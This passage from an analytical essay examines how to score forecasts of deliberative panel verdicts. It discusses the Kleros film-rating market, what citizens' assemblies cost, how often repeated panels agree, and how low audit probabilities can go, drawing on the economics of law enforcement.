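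In an honest attempt to model the jurors, Anas ranked the core projects by how much other software depends on them, which seems a natural measure of importance. The ranking's correlation with the jurors' weights was slightly negative, at −0.13. Jurors gave the most credit to specifications and to the programs that run Ethereum, which few other projects build on.

*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, by Mehta, describes an earlier Gitcoin contest that produced a clearer measure of accuracy. Eleven models forecast how Gitcoin's 23rd round would divide $1.5 million in grants. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random forecasts. But these models were predicting the outcome of a funding round, which is closer to forecasting an opinion poll than a jury's assessment.

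### One man's taste in films

The Kleros experiment is much smaller, but its results are complete. The judge was Clément Lesaege, the company's chief technology officer and one of the designers of Deep Funding's tokens. As Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains, traders forecast the percentile he would give each of 16 films if he watched it. A percentile of 65 means he liked the film more than 65 percent of those he had rated. Traders could study his previous ratings on the film site Criticker.

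Lesaege would watch only five of the 16 films: the three with the highest prices when trading closed, one chosen at random from the other 13, and one he picked himself. Traders made neither a profit nor a loss on the 11 films he didn't watch, and no multiplier was applied to payouts on the five he did. In Kleros' worked example, someone who buys 10 UP tokens on *Demolition Man* for $5.50 gets $7.60 if he rates it 76.

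Trading ran from 5 March to 3 April 2026. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people took part, many of them with $25 or $50 of free credit. Kleros didn't publish the trading volume. The table shows the results.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market forecast | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | High price | 71 | 27 |
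| *Alien* | High price | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | High price | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market was off by 32 points on average. Kleros compares this with 38 for the films' general ratings on Criticker and about 42 for ChatGPT with access only to public information. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had a memory of his preferences, was off by 19. Kleros concludes that traders had picked up "a real signal, not noise" about his taste that the general ratings did not reflect.

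The market was closer than Criticker on three films and further away on two, which could easily be chance. Someone who forecast 50 for every film would have been off by only 22 points. The market also ranked the five films as badly as possible, with an average error of 2.4 places, compared with 1.6 for a random order. Criticker and the ChatGPT forecasts from public information ranked them equally badly.

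Lesaege points to two biases. He is more likely to remember and rate films he liked, so a film has to be good to reach even the middle of his list. He also tends to watch films he expects to enjoy, whereas other people suggested most of the films in the market. Both would make his ratings lower than traders expected.

The way Kleros selected the films probably made the results look worse. If traders overrate some films and underrate others by chance, the overrated ones are more likely to have the highest prices. The market was off by an average of 43 points on the three films that Lesaege watched because of their high prices, compared with 17 on the random one. A single random film can't show how accurate the market was on the other 11, and the three high-priced films are a poor guide to that accuracy.

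The rule also gave traders little reason to correct a price that was much too high. Someone who expected *Alien* to score 23 could buy DOWN tokens at about 30 cents, and each would pay 77 cents if Lesaege watched it and gave it that score. But he was guaranteed to watch it only if it stayed in the top three. The third film closed at 67 and the fifth at 61, so if traders had pushed *Alien* much below 67, another film would have taken its place. *Alien* would then have had a 1 in 13 chance in the random draw, plus whatever chance there was that Lesaege would choose it. The traders who had corrected the price would most likely have only got their money back.

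Letting him choose a film himself distorts prices in the other direction. Suppose a film outside the top three is as likely to be picked at random as by him. He would rate it 50 if it were picked for a random evening, but 76 if he picked it himself, because he picks films when he is in the mood for them. The fair price of an UP token is then 63 cents instead of 50.

Kleros has since announced a second round, in which Lesaege chooses the candidate films himself. This should bring the list closer to what he normally watches. But if Kleros again uses prices to decide which films he sees, traders will still earn little by correcting the prices of the films they think are most overrated. Drawing all five films at random would give every candidate the same 5 in 16 chance of being watched, whatever its price.

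## What deliberation costs and how repeatable its verdicts are

Lesaege needed an evening to judge a film, and most Deep Funding jurors needed a few minutes to compare two projects. A panel on the traffic charge would take dozens of people several days. Governments have published what they paid for such panels, and the prices vary so much that the mayor's choice of format will affect her budget more than any detail of the scoring.

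### What governments have paid

The French climate convention brought 150 randomly selected citizens together for seven sessions. According to CESE, the advisory council that hosted it, they worked across five themes on the single question of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. The government put the total cost at €5,974,675, or nearly €40,000 per citizen, in its reply to a deputy, Sitzenstuhl (*Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*). A later convention on the end of life cost an estimated €4.7 million, according to the senator Bilhac (2023) in *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)*.

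Ireland has paid less. The Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) lists five assemblies since 2016 that cost from €657,000 to €2.05 million, though the two lowest totals leave out some staff pay. The most expensive ran from 2016 to 2018 and covered five topics, including abortion and climate change, at about €410,000 each. The assembly on drugs cost €1.64 million for a single broad question and, according to the Citizens’ Assembly on Drugs Use, met for six weekends.

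In Britain, parliament and two foundations gave £520,000 for a climate assembly of 108 people, according to Climate Assembly UK's *Budget*, though the organisers may not have spent exactly that amount. Involve lists eight topic areas, from air travel to diet, so the funding comes to £65,000 per topic. The Institute for Government gives average costs of £758,000 for a citizens' assembly and £84,000 for a citizens' jury, which is smaller and shorter, but not all organisers reported their costs.

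Local panels can also be expensive. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* describes one in Petaluma, California, that spent five weekends on one land-use dispute and cost $450,000. Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its assembly, but private support and volunteered staff time brought the total value close to $500,000.

A Deliberative Poll surveys a large sample of people before and after they discuss the issues. *America in One Room Deliberative Poll on the 2020 Elections* (Gakhal and Bowlsby, 2019) describes an American one in which 526 voters discussed five issues over four days. The French climate convention spent about €780 per person and session on travel, hotels and meals. At that rate, a meeting of 526 people would cost about €410,000, or €82,000 for each of five issues, excluding pay for the people who recruit, brief and moderate.

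### What an audit could leave out

The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 spent about €249,000, or 12 percent of its total cost, on broadcasting, media services and photography (Oireachtas, 2022). An audit can do without most of this spending.

Facilitation took €2.09 million of the French climate convention's budget, more than four times what the citizens received in allowances. For the convention on the end of life, CESE saved €0.3 million by putting five of its own staff on the facilitation team, but higher travel and hotel costs offset nearly all of the savings. Bilhac recommends doing all facilitation in-house, holding fewer sessions and moving some of them online.

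A language model could do part of the facilitators' work, but even if it had done all of that work for free, the French climate convention would still have cost €3.9 million. Meeting online would have saved up to €0.8 million more on the citizens' travel, hotels and meals. A much cheaper panel would also have to be smaller and meet for less time. Suppose an online panel has 25 members who are each paid $25 an hour to spend six hours on a question, and recruiting each member costs $100. If the briefing, experts and moderators cost another $3,750, the panel costs $10,000. These prices are invented, and a city that wanted members to spend several days on a question would pay more.

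The table shows what 20 and 260 audits would cost in each format. It takes about 260 audits to tell an honest forecast of 0.8 from a forecast of 0.7.

| Format | Cost per question | 20 audits | 260 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| French end-of-life convention | €4.7 million | €94 million | €1.2 billion |
| Irish drugs assembly | €1.6 million | €33 million | €427 million |
| French climate convention, per theme | €1.2 million | €24 million | €311 million |
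| Petaluma assembly | $450,000 | $9 million | $117 million |
| Irish assembly of 2016–2018, per topic | €410,000 | €8.2 million | €107 million |
| Average citizens' jury | £84,000 | £1.7 million | £22 million |
| Climate Assembly UK, per topic | £65,000 | £1.3 million | £17 million |
| Online panel with invented prices | $10,000 | $200,000 | $2.6 million |

No city will pay for 260 national-style assemblies to rank its forecasters, and most could not afford even 20 a year. The mayor therefore has to choose between very few audits and much cheaper panels.

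### Putting many questions to one panel

Climate Assembly UK looks cheap because eight topics shared the cost of one group of people. An organiser could spread the cost further by asking for a verdict on every detailed proposal. The Irish drugs assembly's 36 recommendations (HRB, *Final report of the Citizens’ Assembly on Drugs Use*) cost €46,000 each, and the French convention's 149 proposals (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020, *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*) cost €40,000 each.

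Forecasters couldn't have given probabilities for most of these, because the members worked out the proposals during the meetings. The mayor would have to fix the list of claims before forecasting began. Even then, 36 verdicts from one panel would give her less information than 36 verdicts from separate panels, because the same members, briefings and facilitators affect them all. If every pair of the forecaster's scores had a correlation of 0.1, the 36 verdicts would be equivalent to 36/(1 + 35 × 0.1), or 8, independent ones. The drugs assembly would then have cost about €205,000 per independent verdict.

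Members also have less time for each question. Researchers who followed Climate Assembly UK found that its broad scope reduced how much members learned and how far they endorsed the recommendations. A panel that hurries through 20 unrelated questions may give verdicts closer to opinion poll answers than to the considered view the mayor wants.

### Would a second panel agree?

Forecasters can only predict a verdict to the extent that it doesn't depend on which people happened to take part. The direct way to test this is to convene two or more panels on the same question, with separately recruited members and different facilitators, and compare their verdicts. Governments have little reason to do this, because a second panel doubles the cost and might embarrass them by disagreeing with the first.

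The closest thing to a repeated deliberation comes from Canada, where British Columbia in 2004 and Ontario in 2007 each asked an assembly of randomly selected citizens whether to replace the same kind of voting system. Both assemblies recommended replacing it, but British Columbia's chose the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates, while Ontario's chose a mixture of local and party seats. A forecast that the assembly would recommend change would have been right both times, but a forecast naming either replacement would have been right only once. Because the provinces have different politics, we can't conclude that the disagreement was due to chance.

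There are also reasons to expect two panels in the same city to differ. CAST (2021), a report on Climate Assembly UK, concludes that an assembly's design has an important influence on what it recommends. Bilhac warns that facilitators can affect the final decision and that they help write the report, yet few people question their role. If the mayor's staff run every panel in the same way, these influences will be similar each time. Two panels would then agree more often, but partly because they share a bias. Using one language model to moderate every panel would have the same effect.

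### What disagreement does to the value of a forecast

Suppose each question has a usual verdict, the one that most panels would reach, and any given panel departs from it with probability f. A forecaster who knows the usual verdict should report 1 − f if it is an endorsement and f if it is a rejection. Her expected quadratic score is 1 − f(1 − f) dollars. Someone who knows nothing and reports 0.5 always scores 0.75. The difference is:

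1 − f(1 − f) − 3/4 = 1/4 − f + f² = (1/2 − f)²

Knowing the usual verdict is worth 25 cents a question if panels never depart from it, 9 cents if they depart from it 20% of the time (f = 0.2), and only 1 cent if they do so 40% of the time (f = 0.4). At 40%, even perfect knowledge of the usual verdict is hardly worth paying for, whatever the scoring rule.

Unreliable panels also make good forecasters harder to recognise. By the formula given earlier, telling this forecaster from someone who always reports 0.5 takes 16 × f(1 − f)/(1/2 − f)² audits. That is 9 audits at f = 0.1, 29 at f = 0.2 and 384 at f = 0.4.

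The mayor can estimate the loss without knowing what the usual verdicts are. Two independent panels agree if both reach the usual verdict or both depart from it, so the agreement rate is (1 − f)² + f². Call this rate α. A little algebra gives:

(1/2 − f)² = (2α − 1)/4

If pairs of panels agree 68 percent of the time, knowing the usual verdict is worth 9 cents. If they agreed 63 percent of the time, as Deep Funding's jurors did on core projects, it would be worth 6.5 cents. The formula also holds on average when f varies between questions, as long as the forecaster knows how reliable each verdict is.

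Twenty pairs of panels would give only a rough estimate. If the true agreement rate were 68 percent, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points, and the 9-cent value would be uncertain by about 5 cents. A city could instead run 100 pairs of cheap online panels before committing to a format, which would reduce that uncertainty to about 2 cents. This would cost $2 million at the prices above, so it makes more sense for several cities to share the experiment.

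If organisers publish how a panel's members voted, the split gives some indication of whether a second panel would agree. Suppose 15 of 25 members support the traffic charge. If the only source of error is who happened to be selected, and every level of support among residents was equally likely beforehand, a second panel of 25 would reject the charge about one time in four. If the vote were 24 to 1, a second panel would almost certainly reach the same verdict.

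### Few large panels or many small ones

A larger panel is less likely to return an unusual verdict, but the same budget pays for fewer verdicts. To see which matters more, suppose that on every question 60 percent of residents would favour the usual verdict after deliberating, and that panel members vote independently and decide by majority. One forecaster correctly identifies the usual verdict on 80 percent of questions, and her rival always reports 0.5. She knows her own error rate and the panels', so she forecasts 0.65 or 0.35 with panels of 11, and 0.79 or 0.21 with panels of 101.

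The table gives the number of panels needed for her average lead to equal two standard errors. The last column uses the invented online prices of $250 per member and $3,750 per panel.

| Members per panel | Chance of an unusual verdict | Panels needed | Members in all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25 percent | 157 | 1,727 | $1.02 million |
| 25 | 15 percent | 77 | 1,925 | $770,000 |
| 101 | 2 percent | 33 | 3,333 | $957,000 |

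If members were the only expense, panels of 11 would be best, because the forecaster gets one question in five wrong even when panels are perfectly reliable, and only more questions can average out the luck in which ones it misses. Any cost per panel, on top of its members, favors larger panels. Panels of 25 become cheaper than panels of 11 once that cost reaches that of 2.5 members, and panels of 101 become cheaper than panels of 25 once it reaches that of 32.

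National conventions are well past that point. Even if all facilitation counts as a per-citizen cost, the French climate convention's remaining expenses equalled the cost of 94 more members. An organiser who has to pay for that much preparation has little reason to invite fewer than a hundred people.

The calculation assumes that members vote independently, which is doubtful in a group that spends days talking. One persuasive member can sway others, and a slanted briefing affects everyone. If such influences reversed 15 percent of verdicts at random, the city would need more than twice as many panels, whatever their size. Extra members wouldn't help much, so the money would be better spent on having several teams write and check the briefings.

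### A short discussion for many questions and a long one for a few

The mayor could also hold brief panels on many questions and full panels on a random few of those. Let y be a brief panel's verdict and x, as before, the full panel's. The organiser draws a question for a brief panel with probability p, and then draws it for a full panel with probability h. With A and B equal to 1 when the brief and full panels meet, and 0 otherwise, the forecaster receives:

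(A/p) × [S(r, y) + (B/h) × (S(r, x) − S(r, y))]

This is the earlier baseline payment, with a real discussion in place of the reference forecast. A forecaster who cares only about her average reward should therefore predict what the full panel would conclude, even though most payments depend on a brief panel. The organiser can also choose h after seeing the brief vote, for example to give close votes a better chance of a full panel, as long as she divides by the probability she used.

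Suppose a full panel costs $50,000 and a brief one $1,000. With $1 million, the city can hold either 20 full panels or 17 full panels and 150 brief ones. If a forecaster's scores on the two kinds of verdict have a correlation of 0.7, and the organiser gives the brief scores the best weight, the second plan measures her average score as precisely as 30 full panels would. If the correlation is 0.4, the second plan is no better than the first.

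Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, people's quick and slow judgements were much alike, but the slow ones took at most eight minutes. The city could hold its first full panels on questions that a brief panel had already judged and see how often the verdicts matched. The full panel shouldn't know the brief panel's verdict, or it may simply follow it. Neither panel should see the forecasts it will be used to score.

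### Lotteries in the law

Economists who study law enforcement have long considered when it is better to check rarely and impose larger penalties. Suppose that dumping a load of waste does $100 of harm. A government could catch half of the dumpers and fine them $200, or catch one in a hundred and fine them $10,000. A dumper who cares only about the average expects to pay $100 either way. But the second policy needs far fewer inspectors, which saves people's time, while the larger fine only moves more money from one person to another.

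In 1968 the economist Gary Becker became the first to show that the best fine equals a person's entire wealth if people don't mind risk, according to Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984). The government can then make the chance of detection as low as that fine allows.

The main objection is that people do mind risk. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979), the classic treatment, considers acts that some people ought to commit because the benefit exceeds the harm, such as breaking a contract that no longer makes sense. When fines are large and checks are rare, those people face a small chance of ruin. If they are risk-averse, their worry is a harm that must be weighed against the money saved on inspectors, so a smaller fine with more frequent checks can be better overall.

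This objection applies more strongly to audited forecasts. Under Becker's scheme, people can avoid the risk of a fine by never dumping waste, but an honest forecaster still faces a lottery because the draw decides whether she is paid at all. If she is risk-averse, scaled payments in money also give her a reason to move her forecasts towards 0.5, so the mayor gets worse information as well as unhappier forecasters.

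*A Simple Proposal to Halve Litigation Costs* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 2005) applies the lottery to courts. Judges would dismiss half of all lawsuits at random and double the damages in the rest. Defendants would expect to pay the same as before, so they would have the same reason to be careful. One objection is that half the victims who go to court would get nothing. Rosenberg and Shavell reply that many would receive compensation by settling before they filed, when the lottery could not yet dismiss their claims.

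Hanson had suggested a voluntary version in 1997, which he revisited in *Double Or Nothing Lawsuits, Ten Years On*. A plaintiff takes a complaint to an official who, with equal probability, declares it worthless or doubles its value. The plaintiff can repeat this until the claim is large enough to be worth a trial. After six rounds, about one complaint in 64 would remain, close to the mayor's 2 percent audit rate, and it would be worth 64 times its original value.

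Abramowicz (2025), in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, asks why Rosenberg and Shavell stopped at half the cases. They gave two reasons, the risk to both sides and the danger that defendants couldn't pay larger multiples of the damages. Abramowicz considers trying one case in twenty for twenty times the damages, and thinks plaintiffs could avoid the risk by selling their claims to investors, who would each hold many. Judges would also have more time for each case, which might make their rulings more consistent. The mayor can likewise audit rarely and spend the savings on better panels with a lower f.

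A forecaster who answers 1,000 questions is already like one of those investors. Rosenberg argues in *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* that courts could use simple random sampling to resolve many claims against one business, even if the claims have nothing in common except the defendant. Likewise, the mayor's questions on parking and libraries don't need to be similar, as long as the same person forecasts them all.

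Rosenberg and Shavell also concede that their proposal wouldn't quite halve the cost of litigation, since people would spend more on each remaining trial. Audits have a similar problem. At an audit rate of 2 percent, a forecaster who gave the traffic charge 0.8 is $30 better off if the panel endorses the charge than if it rejects it. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the difference is $6,000, and if 50 forecasters made the same forecast, a total of $300,000 depends on the votes of a few dozen residents. Some of the forecasters might try to find those residents. The rarer the audits, the more the city has to spend on keeping panel members' names secret and forecasters out of the room.

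### How low the audit probability should go

The saving on panels and the cost of risk can be put into one formula. Let c be the cost of a panel, J the number of people who forecast each question, and M the highest possible score in dollars before scaling. The city spends p × c per question on panels. Each forecaster also bears a risk that she would pay roughly a/2 times the variance of her reward to avoid, where a is her aversion to risk. With m as the average squared score when M is $1, the part that depends on p is:

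p × c + J × a × m × M²/(2p)

This is lowest when:

p = M × √(J × a × m/(2c))

Suppose five people forecast each question, a is 0.00004, and M is $111, enough to make half an hour of reading worthwhile in the earlier example. For a belief of 0.8, m is about 0.76. If a panel costs $10,000, the best audit probability is about 1 percent, or 10 panels for 1,000 questions. That probability doubles if the reward doubles, and halves if a panel costs four times as much. The formula is rough and leaves out distorted forecasts and the temptation to influence panels, which are both reasons to audit more often.

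If a panel costs $1.6 million (the Irish drugs assembly cost about that many euros), the formula gives less than one panel per 1,000 questions. The largest payment would be well over $100,000, and the mayor would wait many years before she could tell whether any of her forecasters was better than chance. At this price, her need for verdicts limits how low the audit probability can go before risk does. She should decide how many panels she needs to judge the forecasters, then divide that by the number of questions to get the audit probability.

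If she needs 29 panels to distinguish forecasts of 0.8 from forecasts of 0.5, the audit probability is 2.9 percent for 1,000 questions and 0.29 percent for 10,000. The panels cost the same in both cases, but the multiplier rises from 34 to 345. If she keeps adding questions, she will eventually have to reduce the stakes on each one or find forecasters who can tolerate larger gambles.
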